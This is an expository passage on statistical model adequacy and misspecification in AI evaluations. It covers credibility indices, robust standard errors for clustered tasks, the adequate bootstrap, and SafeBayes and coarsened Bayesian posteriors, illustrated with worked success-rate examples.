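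Rudas, Clogg and Lindsay worked with categorical data, and del Barrio and colleagues extended their idea to continuous measurements, such as the time an AI system takes to finish a task. They use the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. A cumulative curve shows the share of results at or below each value. The analyst may discard or down-weight up to a chosen share of the data, in whatever way brings the remaining curve closest to the model's. If the remaining distance is zero, the real process is the model plus at most that share of contamination.

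With 1,000 observations and 10% trimming, for instance, the analyst can reject the model when the remaining distance exceeds about 0.057. This gives at most a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a model with no more than 10% contamination, and at most a 5% chance of failing to reject the model when the true process is more than 0.063 away. Del Barrio and colleagues simulated data with exactly 10% contamination, and the test almost never rejected the model once they trimmed 11% or more. They needed far larger samples to see this pattern clearly when the contamination was in the middle of the data than when it was off to one side.

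All these methods require someone to choose c. Hodges and Lehmann did not discuss the choice in detail, and compared it to choosing which alternative a test should be able to detect. The choice is especially hard when the distance has no everyday meaning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a real rate of 92% and a predicted rate of 95% is about 0.008, and few people could tell whether that is large. In *Building and using semiparametric tolerance regions for parametric multinomial models* (2009), Liu and Lindsay used this divergence to define the zone, but they later said they had still found it hard to construct a reasonable zone with a simple interpretation. The same difficulty affects the coarsened posterior, a Bayesian method that tolerates small errors in the model.

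### Sample size: how much data would expose the model?

Lindsay and Liu's solution was to convert the distance into a number of observations. Their model credibility index, N*, is the sample size at which a chosen test of fit, at the 5% level, rejects the model half the time. Smaller samples from the real process are hard to distinguish from samples generated by the model. A true model has an infinite index. When the model is close to the real process, they approximate the index by

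N* ≈ δ² / X², where X² = Σ (real − predicted)² / predicted

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and δ² is a constant that depends on the test. For two outcomes and a 5% test, it is 3.84. In the example,

X² = 0.03² / 0.95 + 0.03² / 0.05 = 0.01895

so N* is about 3.84 / 0.01895, or 203. This is also the number of attempts at which the expected z reaches 1.96. If the real rate were 93.5%, half as far from the prediction, the index would be four times as large.

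Unlike a significance test, the index does not penalise a model for being tested on a large dataset. Lindsay and Liu compare how well independence between rows and columns describes two tables. One classifies 592 people by eye and hair colour, and the other has 25,263 records of income and number of children. The chi-squared statistic is 138 for the first and 569 for the second, and an ordinary test decisively rejects independence in both cases. Yet independence describes the second table better, despite the larger statistic, with a credibility index of 425 against 32 for the first. Income and number of children were close to independent, and the test detected the small departure because the sample was so large.

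The index depends on which test is used. Lindsay and Liu fitted a normal distribution to the blood pressures of 1,239 women and got an index of 315 with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is most sensitive near the centre of a distribution. Two other tests gave 220 and 240. Lindsay and Liu regard these values as similar, because the square root of the index is more meaningful and the square roots range only from about 15 to 18. An evaluator should pick a test that is sensitive to the errors that matter for the evaluation.

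Estimating the index well also takes a lot of data. Lindsay and Liu estimate it by drawing many smaller samples from the full dataset, and they warn that the results are quite uncertain unless the dataset is more than about ten times the size of the index. An evaluator would therefore want more than 2,000 attempts to estimate an index of 203. With that many attempts, the evaluator could estimate the success rate to within about 1.2 points, which would probably be more useful.

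Kenney and Gu (2018), in *The Adequate Bootstrap*, object that the index does not match people's sense of a close approximation, because some errors are much easier to detect than others of the same size. If the evaluation model predicted 50% and the real rate were 47%, the gap would again be three points, but the index would be about 1,070 instead of 203. The index also tends to be larger for grouped data, which carry less information than individual results, so an evaluator could raise a model's index just by recording less. Kenney and Gu still use the underlying idea in their adequate bootstrap, which bases confidence intervals on samples small enough that a test would not reject the model.

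In the example, an index of 203 means that 100 attempts would probably not expose the error and that 1,000 would, but it does not show whether a company can rely on the AI system.

### Consequence: the error should not change the decision

A company deciding whether to use the system can judge the evaluation model by what would happen if it acted on the prediction. The cost of the model's error is

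loss = W(best action) − W(action chosen using the model)

where W is the average benefit of an action at the real success rate. The model is adequate if the loss is zero, or smaller than some amount the company is willing to bear.

Suppose each success saves the company $1 and each failure costs it $9, so the system is worth using if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. The model predicts 95%, so the company uses the system. At the real rate of 92%, the company gains an average of 20 cents per task instead of the 50 cents it expected. The model's error does no harm here, because the company would have made the same choice if it had known the real rate. If each failure costs $14 instead, the break-even rate rises to 93.3%. The predicted rate is still above that, so the company uses the system, but the same three-point error now leads it to lose an average of 20 cents per task.

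This also answers the question Hodges and Lehmann left open. If a failure costs $9, the prediction can be up to 5 points too high before it leads to the wrong decision, so the tolerance is 5 points. If a failure costs $14, the tolerance is 1.7 points. The tolerance applies only to predictions that are too high, because a prediction of 95% for a system whose real rate is 99% leads to the right decision at either cost.

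Like Parker's single-instance definition, this standard lets a model pass by luck, since one that predicted 100% would also lead to the right decision when failures cost $9. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) deals with this by judging a model over all the states of the world that the decision maker considers possible. For each state, the analyst works out how well decisions based on the model would turn out on average. The model is useful if those decisions do acceptably well across the states, relative to the best that anyone could achieve. John Tukey made a related recommendation in an unpublished paper quoted in Davies's *An Approximation Based Theory to Linear Regression* (2024). He approved of valuing models for their consequences instead of their truth, but thought statisticians should go further and choose between procedures by testing them on models that challenge them.

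Since the company does not know the real rate, it cannot calculate its loss exactly, but it can calculate what the uncertainty costs on average. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) does this for models that predict medical risks. It compares the expected benefit of choosing an action now with the expected benefit of choosing after learning the truth. With two options, using the system (average benefit B) or not using it (benefit zero), the difference is

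value of perfect information = E[max(0, B)] − max(0, E[B])

where E is the average over the company's uncertainty about the real rate. If failures cost $9 and 92% of attempts succeeded, this is about 4 cents per task after 100 attempts and 0.03 cents after 1,000. The company can compare that figure with the cost of further testing. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013) applies similar reasoning to the model itself, to determine when it is best to stop improving it and act.

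This definition comes closest of the four to what Parker means by adequacy for a purpose, and it requires the most information. A company may know what a failed task costs, but public evaluators do not know all the decisions their evaluation will inform. Some harms are also very hard to price. In those cases evaluators can instead use a distance in plain units, such as percentage points of success, and let readers apply their own tolerances.

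### A small average gap can hide a large one

The choice of discrepancy measure can determine whether the evaluation model counts as adequate, as the deletion tasks show. Suppose that they make up 5% of all easy tasks and that the system's real success rate is 35% on them and 95% on the rest. The average is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 35% = 92%, as before. The evaluation model is within the 5-point tolerance if the discrepancy is measured by the average, where it is wrong by 3 points, but far outside it if the measure is the largest gap for any kind of task, which is 60 points.

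An evaluator who looks only at the average would not notice the problem even with a larger sample. With 100,000 attempts, the equivalence test would give even stronger evidence that the average gap is under 5 points. The credibility index would also stay at 203 if the evaluator's test counted only total successes.

Suppose that each success still saves $1 and an ordinary failure costs $9, but a failed deletion costs $100. The model predicts 95% success on both kinds of task, which implies a gain of about $270 per 1,000 tasks, but the company would lose about $2,760.

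To measure the largest gap, the evaluator has to decide in advance which kinds of task to separate and then collect enough attempts at each. Even if the real rate on deletion tasks were 92%, the evaluator would need about 500 attempts at them for an even chance of showing that the prediction was within 5 points. Getting those 500 by drawing easy tasks at random would take about 10,000 attempts, so it would be more efficient to test deletion tasks separately. Nobody can do this for every conceivable category. With ten attempts per category, a 90% interval around 92% would extend about 14 points on either side, too wide to show whether the prediction was within 5 points.

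The same thing happens with real data. Davies compared the lengths of study of 258 German students with the gamma distributions, a skewed family. Many members of the family were adequate when he looked only at the mean and standard deviation, but none were when he added up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of students at each length of study. The histograms had different shapes, which the mean and standard deviation did not reveal.

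A test can reject a model because of a feature that nobody cares about. Lindsay and Liu tested the heights of 2,603 women for normality. The test did not reject normality for heights recorded to a tenth of a centimetre, but it did after they rounded the same heights to whole centimetres. Tukey thought that statisticians should state which aspects of the data they will ignore. For example, a continuous model implies that nearly all measurements are irrational numbers, and no recorded measurement is. The choice of features is therefore part of any claim that a statistical model is adequate for an AI evaluation. An evaluator who says that the model fits "in average success rate" claims much less than one who says that it fits for every kind of task with serious consequences.

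### Is closeness to the data closeness to the world?

A statistical model can match a dataset perfectly and still mislead people about the world. Kenney and Gu describe a contrived case in which someone contaminates data from a normal distribution so that the result is another normal distribution with a slightly larger variance. No one could detect the contamination from the data alone. Leaked benchmark questions could have the same effect, because a statistical model can match an AI system's results on them exactly even if the system would do badly on new questions.

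In his 2011 slides, Davies asks for a concept of approximation that does not depend on truth, and he describes the aim as being close to the data rather than the truth. But in *On p-values* he says that the copper measurements are taken to estimate how much copper is in the water, and that estimating a model's parameters does not achieve this until someone connects the parameters to the real world. With a normal distribution, the natural choice is to identify the mean with the amount of copper. A log-normal distribution is skewed, so its mean and median differ, and either could represent the amount of copper.

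He therefore makes the connection without relying on any particular family of models, by identifying the amount of copper with a kind of average that limits the influence of extreme readings. He calculates this average for every distribution that is close enough to the data, which gives a range of 1.964 to 2.067 milligrams per litre. If he replaces the smallest reading with zero, the range stays the same, but no normal distribution is adequate. He calls the choice of average an empirical question. A member of the committee that wrote the German standard for analysing water told him that, in his experience, the median worked better than the mean but worse than the mean with outliers removed.

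An evaluator can copy part of this, replacing the amount of copper in the water with the success rate on a defined population of tasks. But Davies's method assumes that the readings come from the water in question, and the chemists had experience with other samples. For a benchmark with leaked questions, the equivalent of that experience would be results on fresh questions. An evaluator can apply all four definitions to those results too, but still has to collect them.

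## What do frequentist results mean when the model is false?

The long-run guarantee of a 95% confidence interval holds only if the evaluation model's assumptions are true. If they are false, the interval may be too narrow, centred on the wrong number, or both. Statisticians have a standard correction for the width but no general one for the centre, because with more data the interval closes in on the value that makes the false model fit best, which may not be what the evaluator wanted to know.

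*Frequentism-as-model* (Hennig, 2020) gives an example in which the number a model estimates can differ from the number the researcher wants. A researcher fits a normal distribution to the changes in patients' blood pressure after a treatment. In 99% of patients the change averages about −1.01, and the remaining 1% of readings are all +100. The overall mean is zero, so the estimated centre of the normal distribution approaches zero as data accumulate. If the readings of +100 are recording errors, the treatment lowers blood pressure and the confidence interval covers the wrong number. If they are real, the mean may be the right target. The researcher has to decide which is the case from knowledge of how the readings arose.

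### What robust standard errors repair

In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White worked out how much an estimate varies when the model is false. He considered maximum likelihood estimates from a large number n of independent observations. Under suitable conditions, such an estimate is approximately normally distributed around the best-fitting false value, with variance

A⁻¹ B A⁻¹ / n

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the data under the model. A is its average curvature per observation at the best-fitting value, with the sign reversed, and measures how much information each observation would carry if the model were true. B is the variance of its slope from one observation to the next, and reflects how much the observations actually vary. If the model is true, A equals B and the variance reduces to 1/(nA), the ordinary formula. If the model is false, A and B usually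 differ, and the ordinary standard error can be too small or too large. The *robust standard error* is the square root of White's variance, with A and B estimated from the data.

Suppose an AI system attempts 200 tasks, in 20 families of 10 similar tasks, and succeeds half the time. Results within a family have a correlation of 0.3, so if the system passes one task, it has a 65% chance of passing another in the same family. An evaluator who ignores the families calculates a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points.

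White's formula needs independent observations, so the evaluator should treat each family as one observation, the number of successes out of ten. If the attempts were independent, this number would have a variance of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, which makes it 9.25. Then

A = 10 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 40

B = 9.25 / (0.5 × 0.5)² = 148

ordinary standard error = √(1 / (20 × 40)) = 3.5 points

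robust standard error = √(148 / (20 × 40²)) = 6.8 points

The 200 attempts carry as much information as about 54 independent ones (200 / 3.7). If the system passes 100 tasks, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 43% to 57% and the robust one from 37% to 63%. The ordinary interval would contain the average success rate over all families of this kind in about 69% of evaluations.

More attempts at tasks from the same families make the problem worse, because the ordinary standard error keeps shrinking while the actual standard error hardly changes.

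| Tasks | Ordinary standard error | Real standard error | How often the ordinary 95% interval contains the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 families of 10 | 3.5 points | 6.8 points | 69% |
| 20 families of 100 | 1.1 points | 6.2 points | 28% |
| 200 families of 10 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 69% |

Twenty families with this correlation provide no more information than about 67 independent attempts, however many tasks each family contains. The evaluator needs more families both to exceed that limit and to estimate the robust standard error, which could easily be off by a sixth with only 20.

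Hennig describes a medical case with the same structure. In 2005, a meta-analysis in *The Lancet* combined eight studies that compared homeopathy with a placebo. The studies included several thousand patients in total, but the statistical model gave each study its own random effect, so the effective sample size was eight. Only two of the eight used homeopathy in the way many homeopaths consider proper. The analysis found no evidence of an effect beyond placebo, but its confidence interval was very wide. The journal ran an editorial called "The end of homeopathy". Hennig argues that one could equally conclude from the statistical evidence alone that there had not yet been enough studies.

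In the task-family example, the false model's best-fitting success rate is the average over families, which is what the evaluator wants, so only the interval's width needs correcting. Suppose instead that an automatic grader accepts some wrong answers, so that the system's graded success rate is 50% but its real one is 42%. With 20 families, the robust interval would still contain 42% in about 78% of evaluations, but only because it is so wide. With 500 families, it would extend 2.7 points on either side of the estimate and almost never contain 42%. The robust standard error would be correct, but the evaluator would have a precise estimate of the graded success rate rather than the real one.

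### Why passing a test of fit is not enough

The statistician Peter Huber warned against testing a model first and using the ordinary formulas if it passes, which an evaluator might do to avoid these problems. In a 2011 book, in a passage that Davies quotes, Huber observed that statisticians are used to acting as if a model were true when a goodness-of-fit test does not reject it. He called this "logically inadmissible" and added that it can be "misleading and dangerous".

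One reason is that a test can easily miss a discrepancy that matters. If the correlation within families were 0.1 instead of 0.3, a standard chi-squared test for differences between the 20 families would miss it about a third of the time. The ordinary 95% interval would then contain the average rate in only about 84% of evaluations. An evaluator who did not know about the families would have no reason to run that test.

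Some kinds of dependence are undetectable in principle. Hennig gives the extreme example of a model in which the first result is random and determines all the others. No sequence of results could rule this model out, so a researcher can reject it only because of what they know about the process. He also mentions psychological tests in which a participant occasionally tells the next participant about the questions, which can strongly affect the results without leaving any regular pattern.

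Davies objects to the two-stage procedure in which a statistician first checks whether a family of distributions fits the data, then treats the family as true and calculates intervals without accounting for that check. A family can pass the check even when the great majority of its members fit badly. Davies's approximation regions avoid this by testing every member separately, with no second stage.

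Testing a model's assumptions before using it can make a true model false, which Hennig calls the misspecification paradox. Suppose an evaluator assumes that attempts are independent, but only after checking that the sequence of passes and fails contains no unusually long runs. Independent attempts sometimes produce long runs. Discarding those sequences makes a fail more likely after several passes in the ones that remain, so the attempts are no longer independent. Hennig thinks this usually does little harm if the model was true before the test. If the model was false in a way that matters, though, the analysis often works no better on data that passed the test, and sometimes works worse.

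Hennig and M. Iqbal Shamsudheen reviewed studies of procedures that test a model's assumptions first and then use the result to choose between two methods. The findings were mixed, and surprisingly many of the studies advised against testing assumptions first. But Hennig and Shamsudheen also proved that if the model is true for some datasets and false for others, these procedures can, under certain conditions, detect real effects more often than always using either method. Hennig suspects that the tests in common use are part of the problem, because few of them check for the specific violations that would lead to a wrong conclusion.

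### Error rates when both candidates are wrong

Significance tests have the same weakness as confidence intervals, because their stated error rates also depend on the model being true. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* (Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly this can go wrong with a test that chooses between two success rates, 75% and 50%. The test treats 75% as the default and sets the cutoff so that, if 75% is true, it wrongly chooses 50% only 5% of the time. In the example, the true rate is 65%, so both candidates are false, but 75% is the better answer because it is closer, both in percentage points and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

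As the sample grows, the probability that the test rejects 75% in favor of 50% approaches 1. This probability is already about 70% after 100 attempts and over 90% after 200. The test checks only whether the results are too low to have come from a rate of 75%, and more data makes it clearer that they are. By design, the test then accepts the only alternative, 50%, even though it is worse.

Dennis and colleagues concede that a different pair of hypotheses seems to solve the problem in this example. With "at least 75%" tested against "below 75%", the real rate falls under the second hypothesis, so rejecting the first is correct. But this works because one of the hypotheses is now true. The problem can return if the results vary more than those of independent attempts would, as they do in the 20 task families. If the average rate there is exactly 50%, a one-sided 5% test of "at least 50%" that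 ignores the families will reject that hypothesis about 20% of the time. With 100 tasks per family, the rejection rate rises to about 38%.

Dennis and colleagues recommend comparing likelihoods against a fixed threshold instead. The evaluator calculates how probable the results are under each candidate and claims strong evidence for one only if the results are, say, at least eight times as probable under it as under the other. By their formulas, with a threshold of eight, the chance of finding strong evidence for the wrong candidate peaks at about 21% after roughly 100 attempts and falls to about 8% after 1,000. It approaches zero as attempts increase, provided that one candidate is closer to the truth.

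This method finds the better of two false models, which may still be inadequate for the evaluator's purpose. Suppose a company will use the AI system only if it succeeds more than 70% of the time. The real rate is 65%, so the company should not use it. The 75% model is closer to the real rate than the 50% model, but it would lead the company to use the system, while the 50% model would not.

### Tests and intervals as statements of compatibility

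Hennig thinks that frequentist methods are still usable despite these problems if people claim less for them. Under his *frequentism-as-model*, a researcher temporarily thinks about a situation as if a probability model had generated the data, without asserting that it did. A test then checks whether the data are compatible with the model, and a confidence interval contains the parameter values compatible with the data. The interval from 37% to 63% contains the success rates that are compatible with the results if we treat the families as independent draws. The 95% describes how the method would perform if the model were true.

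Compatibility, like adequacy in Davies's sense, depends on which features the researcher compares. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (Hennig, 2020) explains that a flat line may pass a test of its slope because the real relationship is curved, while a test for curvature would reject the same line. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (Rovetta, 2025) adds that inside a model, where its assumptions are true by definition, every outcome the model allows is fully compatible with it, however rare. The assumptions can fail only in the real world, so a surprising result counts against a model only when someone uses the model to describe that world.

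Hennig introduces "interpretational equivalence" to decide which failures matter. Two models are interpretationally equivalent if the researcher would draw the same conclusion whichever were true. For example, someone who wants to know whether a treatment changes blood pressure would conclude that it doesn't if the changes were symmetric around zero, whatever the exact shape of their distribution. A good test should therefore rarely reject "no change" for any such distribution, even if the test's formula assumes a normal one.

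By this standard, the common t-test for a mean is much more robust to some false assumptions than to others. Hennig's simulations and earlier work by Noel Cressie suggest that, with a nominal error rate of 5%, it is very hard to push the real rate above 7% by changing the shape of the distribution. Dependence between observations can easily push it much higher. Hennig imagines salespeople who attend a seminar together and learn from each other, so their sales improve although the instructor taught them nothing. This suggests evaluators should worry more about dependence between related tasks than about the exact shape of a distribution.

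Many models are compatible with any dataset, including models that contradict each other, so a result that is merely compatible with the data seems to support nothing in particular. Hennig accepts this, and also that different good models may lead to contradictory conclusions. He therefore looks for conclusions that stay the same when researchers change the model, the measurements and the way they collect data. No single analysis can establish this stability, and he thinks that neglecting this fact is a major reason why so many published findings fail to replicate. He also accepts that researchers must exclude some highly irregular models without evidence, because they could learn nothing if those models were correct.

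The logistic and normal curves agree about average success rates but not about very hard tasks, so on this reply an evaluator can rely on the average but can't count either curve's figure for a very hard task as a finding. But a result is only known to be stable across the alternatives that somebody has tried. If every analysis uses the same lenient grader, they will all agree on 50% and all be wrong, which is why Hennig wants researchers to vary the measurements as well as the model.

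### The adequate bootstrap

Another approach is to widen the interval until it reflects doubt about the model. Kenney and Gu do this with their adequate bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap draws many new samples of the original size from the data, with replacement, and uses the spread of the resulting estimates to form an interval. The adequate bootstrap draws smaller samples:

1. Choose a test of whether the model fits, such as a chi-squared test at the 5% level.
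2. Draw samples of many different sizes from the data, with replacement, and record which ones the test rejects.
3. Estimate how the rejection rate rises with sample size, and find the critical size, at which the test rejects the model half the time (as in Lindsay and Liu's credibility index).
4. Draw many samples of that size, estimate the parameter in each, and take the range of the middle 95% of estimates.

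If the test would reject the model less than half the time even at the full sample size, the method uses the full sample size and becomes an ordinary bootstrap. Kenney and Gu reason that a researcher who had collected only the critical amount of data might well have accepted the model and trusted the interval. The researcher should not lose that trust on learning that a larger sample would show that the model is false, since the same is true of almost any model.

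One test of the adequate bootstrap used simulated samples of 20,000 values from a normal distribution, with 2% of the values replaced by contamination from another normal distribution. Across three kinds of contamination, the ordinary 95% interval contained the main distribution's mean in only 86 to 146 of 1,000 simulations, while the adequate bootstrap's interval contained it in 880 to 1,000. For one kind of contamination, though, the typical critical size was 101 values out of 20,000, and the adequate bootstrap's interval was about 20 times as wide as when there was almost no contamination. That interval contained the mean in every simulation, so it was wider than a 95% interval needs to be.

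Kenney and Gu recommend the method for cases where nobody knows how the model is wrong. If an evaluator does know, a specialised method is usually better. In the example with 20 task families, the critical size is about four families by a rough calculation. The interval would then extend about 30 points on either side of the estimate, compared with about 13 points using the robust standard error.

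The method assumes that a discrepancy large enough to shift the estimate will usually also make the model fit badly. Its worst simulation result, 880 successes, came when the contaminated data were most likely to resemble a normal distribution, because the test then had trouble rejecting the model. Kenney and Gu also define coverage differently from usual. They calculate it over many randomly chosen discrepancies, because with a large sample and a fixed discrepancy, the interval will contain the true value either almost always or almost never. Their basic theory treats all directions of error as equally likely, so few discrepancies shift the estimate without spoiling the fit. Leaked questions, or a grader that is equally lenient on every kind of task, could produce one of those few.

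## What does a Bayesian probability mean when every candidate model is false?

Bayesians usually read a posterior probability as the probability that a hypothesis is true. On this reading, an evaluator who knows that every hypothesis is false should give each one a probability of zero, whatever the results. Yet people routinely give such hypotheses positive probabilities. Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, calls this the interpretive problem and traces it to the first axiom of probability, which requires the probabilities of all the hypotheses to add up to one. On the usual reading, this means that one of them is true.

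A false statistical model does not always create this problem. Someone who weighs an object may wrongly assume that the scale's errors follow a normal distribution. The object still has a mass, so it makes sense to say there is a 50% chance that it weighs 2 kg, although the bad assumption can make the 50% inaccurate. Vassend contrasts this with a straight-line model of how rainfall depends on air pressure. If the real relationship is curved, no constant slope exists, and every hypothesis about its value is false. A success rate on a defined population of tasks is like the mass, while the ability in an item response model is like the slope. But the problem can also affect success rates if the evaluator considers only a few values and none is right.

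### Two wrong success rates

An evaluator considers two hypotheses about an AI system, that it succeeds on 95% of tasks and that it succeeds on 85%, and starts with even odds between them. The real rate is 92%. Each success multiplies the odds for 95% by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.15, or one third. The expected change in the logarithm of the odds is therefore

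0.92 × ln(0.95 / 0.85) + 0.08 × ln(0.05 / 0.15) = 0.01444 per attempt

After 100 attempts, the expected log-odds are 1.444, or about 4 to 1 in favor of the 95% hypothesis. After 1,000 attempts, they are 14.44, or about 1.9 million to 1. At those odds, the evaluator gives the false 95% hypothesis a probability of 99.99995%.

The odds grow because 95% is the nearer candidate in relative entropy, which is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence between the real rate and the candidate is 0.0081 for 95% and 0.0225 for 85%, and the difference is the 0.0144 above. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the general result. Under fairly mild conditions,

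posterior(θ) ≈ prior(θ) × exp(−n(d(θ) − d\*))

where d(θ) is the relative entropy between the real process and candidate θ, and d\* is the smallest value that any candidate achieves. Every candidate except the nearest loses probability exponentially fast. The odds depend only on differences between candidates, so a posterior near 100% means that the others are worse, and the winner may still be a long way from the real process. If two candidates tie, the posterior can switch between them forever.

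The candidate nearest the truth in relative entropy is not always the nearest in percentage points. If the real rate were 90.5%, the 95% hypothesis would be off by 4.5 points and the 85% hypothesis by 5.5. But after 1,000 attempts the expected odds would be about 41 to 1 in favor of 85%, because failures are rare at a 95% success rate, so each one is strong evidence against the 95% hypothesis.

The obvious remedy is to consider every rate from 0% to 100%. With a flat prior, 920 successes in 1,000 attempts then give a 95% credible interval from about 90% to 94%, which contains the real rate. Most evaluation models can't be fixed so easily, because nobody can list every way task families, graders and broken tools might affect the results.

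### What could the 99.99995% mean?

One suggestion is that the probability of the 95% hypothesis is the probability that it is approximately true. Vassend rejects this because several hypotheses can be approximately true at once. If "approximately true" means within 5 percentage points, then rates of 90%, 92% and 95% are all approximately true of a system whose real rate is 92%. Bayes's rule divides a total probability of one among the hypotheses, so they must exclude each other. Hennig reports a similar objection from Davies. If a normal distribution with a mean of 0 approximates some process well, so does one with a mean of 0.0000000001, and it would be strange if the success of one counted against the other.

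The psychologist Richard Morey and his colleagues hold that models are neither true nor false. They recommend stating odds between models, which doesn't assume that a true model exists. Vassend replies that this doesn't solve the problem, because they still have to explain what odds of 5 to 1 between two such models mean.

He proposes reading the posterior as the probability that a hypothesis is the closest to the truth of those on the list. Some hypothesis is always closest, so the first axiom holds. Usually only one is closest, so the hypotheses exclude each other. The probability depends on the list and on how closeness is measured. If the evaluator added 92% to the list, the odds against 95% after 1,000 attempts would be about 3,200 to 1.

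This reading gives the wrong number in the example. By relative entropy, 95% is closer than 85% whenever the real rate is above about 90.8%. An evaluator who started with a flat prior over all rates and saw 920 successes in 1,000 attempts would be about 90% confident that the rate is above that threshold, far below 99.99995%. The higher figure comes from assuming that the rate is exactly 95% or exactly 85%. Vassend warns against treating his probability as an ordinary probability that a hypothesis is closest to the truth, and describes it as a separate attitude towards the hypothesis. That avoids a contradiction, but it gives the evaluator no reason to bet at 1.9 million to 1 that 95% is closer.

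The philosopher Jan Sprenger's proposal, which Vassend discusses, fits the number better. Sprenger reads the probability of a false hypothesis as how strongly someone would believe it if they supposed that one of the hypotheses on the list were true. People reason the same way when they say that a coin in a locked cabinet would have a 50% chance of landing heads if someone tossed it, even if nobody ever does. On this reading, the 99.99995% is correct, because an evaluator who knew that the rate was either 95% or 85% should be almost certain that it was 95%.

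Vassend objects that Sprenger's reading requires some way to work out what people would believe if a false hypothesis were true. They have to decide which imaginary worlds are most like the real one, which takes a measure of similarity much like the one Vassend's own proposal needs. He argues that any ranking of worlds by similarity produces a ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth, and vice versa, so each proposal can be translated into the other. His objection applies mostly to choosing a prior, since the evaluation model already specifies how probable the results would be at each rate. The bigger limitation of Sprenger's reading is that the probability describes an imaginary situation, so an evaluator needs a separate reason to think that the false supposition does little harm before relying on that probability.

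### When the posterior misses the best candidate

A posterior does not always settle on the candidate closest to the truth, so it can be an unreliable guide even for choosing between false models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) demonstrates this with a simulated regression problem. The simulation tosses a fair coin for each data point. On heads, it draws x at random between −1 and 1, and draws y from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. On tails, it sets both x and y to zero. The best prediction of y is therefore always zero.

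The candidate models were polynomials of increasing degree, and all of them wrongly assumed that the noise in y was equally large everywhere, when half of the points had no noise at all. But the simplest candidate, a flat line, gave the best predictions and was also the closest to the true distribution in relative entropy.

With 100 data points and polynomials up to degree 50, standard Bayesian regression fitted the noise and predicted badly. The results were much the same when Grünwald and van Ommen replaced the powers of x with independent variables. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models, whose predictions were far from the best available. The points at zero caused these failures, even though they lie exactly on the correct line. When they trained the same method only on the other points, it predicted well.

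They attribute the failure to averaging. A Bayesian prediction averages over many candidates, and an average of several false distributions can give the data a higher probability than the best single candidate does. Bayes's rule favours whatever gives the data a high probability, even if the predicted values of y get worse.

According to Gelman and Shalizi, the conditions for a posterior to settle on the candidates nearest the truth are not too demanding. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the existing theorems need much stronger conditions when every candidate is false than when one is true, and they give an example, a fairly ordinary regression, where the posterior fails to settle on the nearest candidates. They showed this failure by simulation, not proof, and say that whether it happens with real data needs further study.

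Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

A learning rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the rate according to how well earlier data predict later data. In the example with 100 points, it chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across their main experiments, it did much better than standard Bayesian regression when the model was false and hardly worse when the model was true. Putting a prior on the learning rate and estimating it in the usual Bayesian way did not work nearly as well.

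A fixed learning rate only delays false certainty in the example with two success rates. With a learning rate of 0.4, the expected odds in favor of the 95% success rate would be about 320 to 1 after 1,000 attempts, and they would keep growing with more attempts.

### Allowing for results that are only close to the model's

Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, limit how certain the posterior can become. Ordinary updating treats the observed results as if one of the candidates had produced them. Miller and Dunson suppose instead that a candidate produced some ideal results, which nobody sees, and that the observed results are close to those. Their *coarsened posterior* is

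P(θ | d(ideal results, observed results) < R)

where d is a discrepancy measure and R is the tolerance. People rarely know exactly how large a discrepancy to expect, so R has a prior of its own, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α. If d is based on relative entropy, the coarsened posterior is approximately

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^(α / (α + n))

The approximation is good when the number of observations, n, is much larger or much smaller than α. In a simple test with two possible outcomes, Miller and Dunson could see no difference between the graphs of the approximation and the exact answer.

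The power shrinks as observations accumulate, so n attempts count as αn / (α + n) attempts, which is always less than α. With α = 100, 1,000 attempts count as about 91, and the expected odds for the 95% hypothesis fall to about 3.7 to 1. The table gives the expected odds under each method.

| Attempts | Ordinary updating | Learning rate of 0.4 | Coarsened, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
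| 1,000 | 1.9 million to 1 | 320 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁶³ to 1 | about 10²⁵ to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |

The evaluator sets a tolerance by choosing α, since 1/α is the average relative entropy they are willing to attribute to error in the model. If α is 100, the tolerance is 0.01, slightly more than the relative entropy of 0.008 between the real rate of 92% and the hypothesized rate of 95%. A relative entropy of 0.01 corresponds to a shortfall of about 3.4 percentage points from a predicted rate of 95%, or about 7 points from one of 50%.

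Miller and Dunson also suggest setting α to N in order to tolerate any error that would take at least N observations to detect. This choice resembles Lindsay and Liu's credibility index, which Miller and Dunson name as a major influence. The index was 203 for the 95% model, and with α = 203 the odds after 1,000 attempts would be about 11 to 1.

Their example is a laboratory that wants to know whether a success rate is exactly 50%, but small faults in the experiment have shifted the observed rate to 51%. They choose α = 1,250 to allow for shifts of about 2 percentage points. By their formulas, if 51% of 100,000 trials succeed, the ordinary posterior gives the 50% hypothesis a probability of about 1 in 2 million, and the coarsened posterior gives it 96%. If 56% succeed, which is well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability is below 1%.

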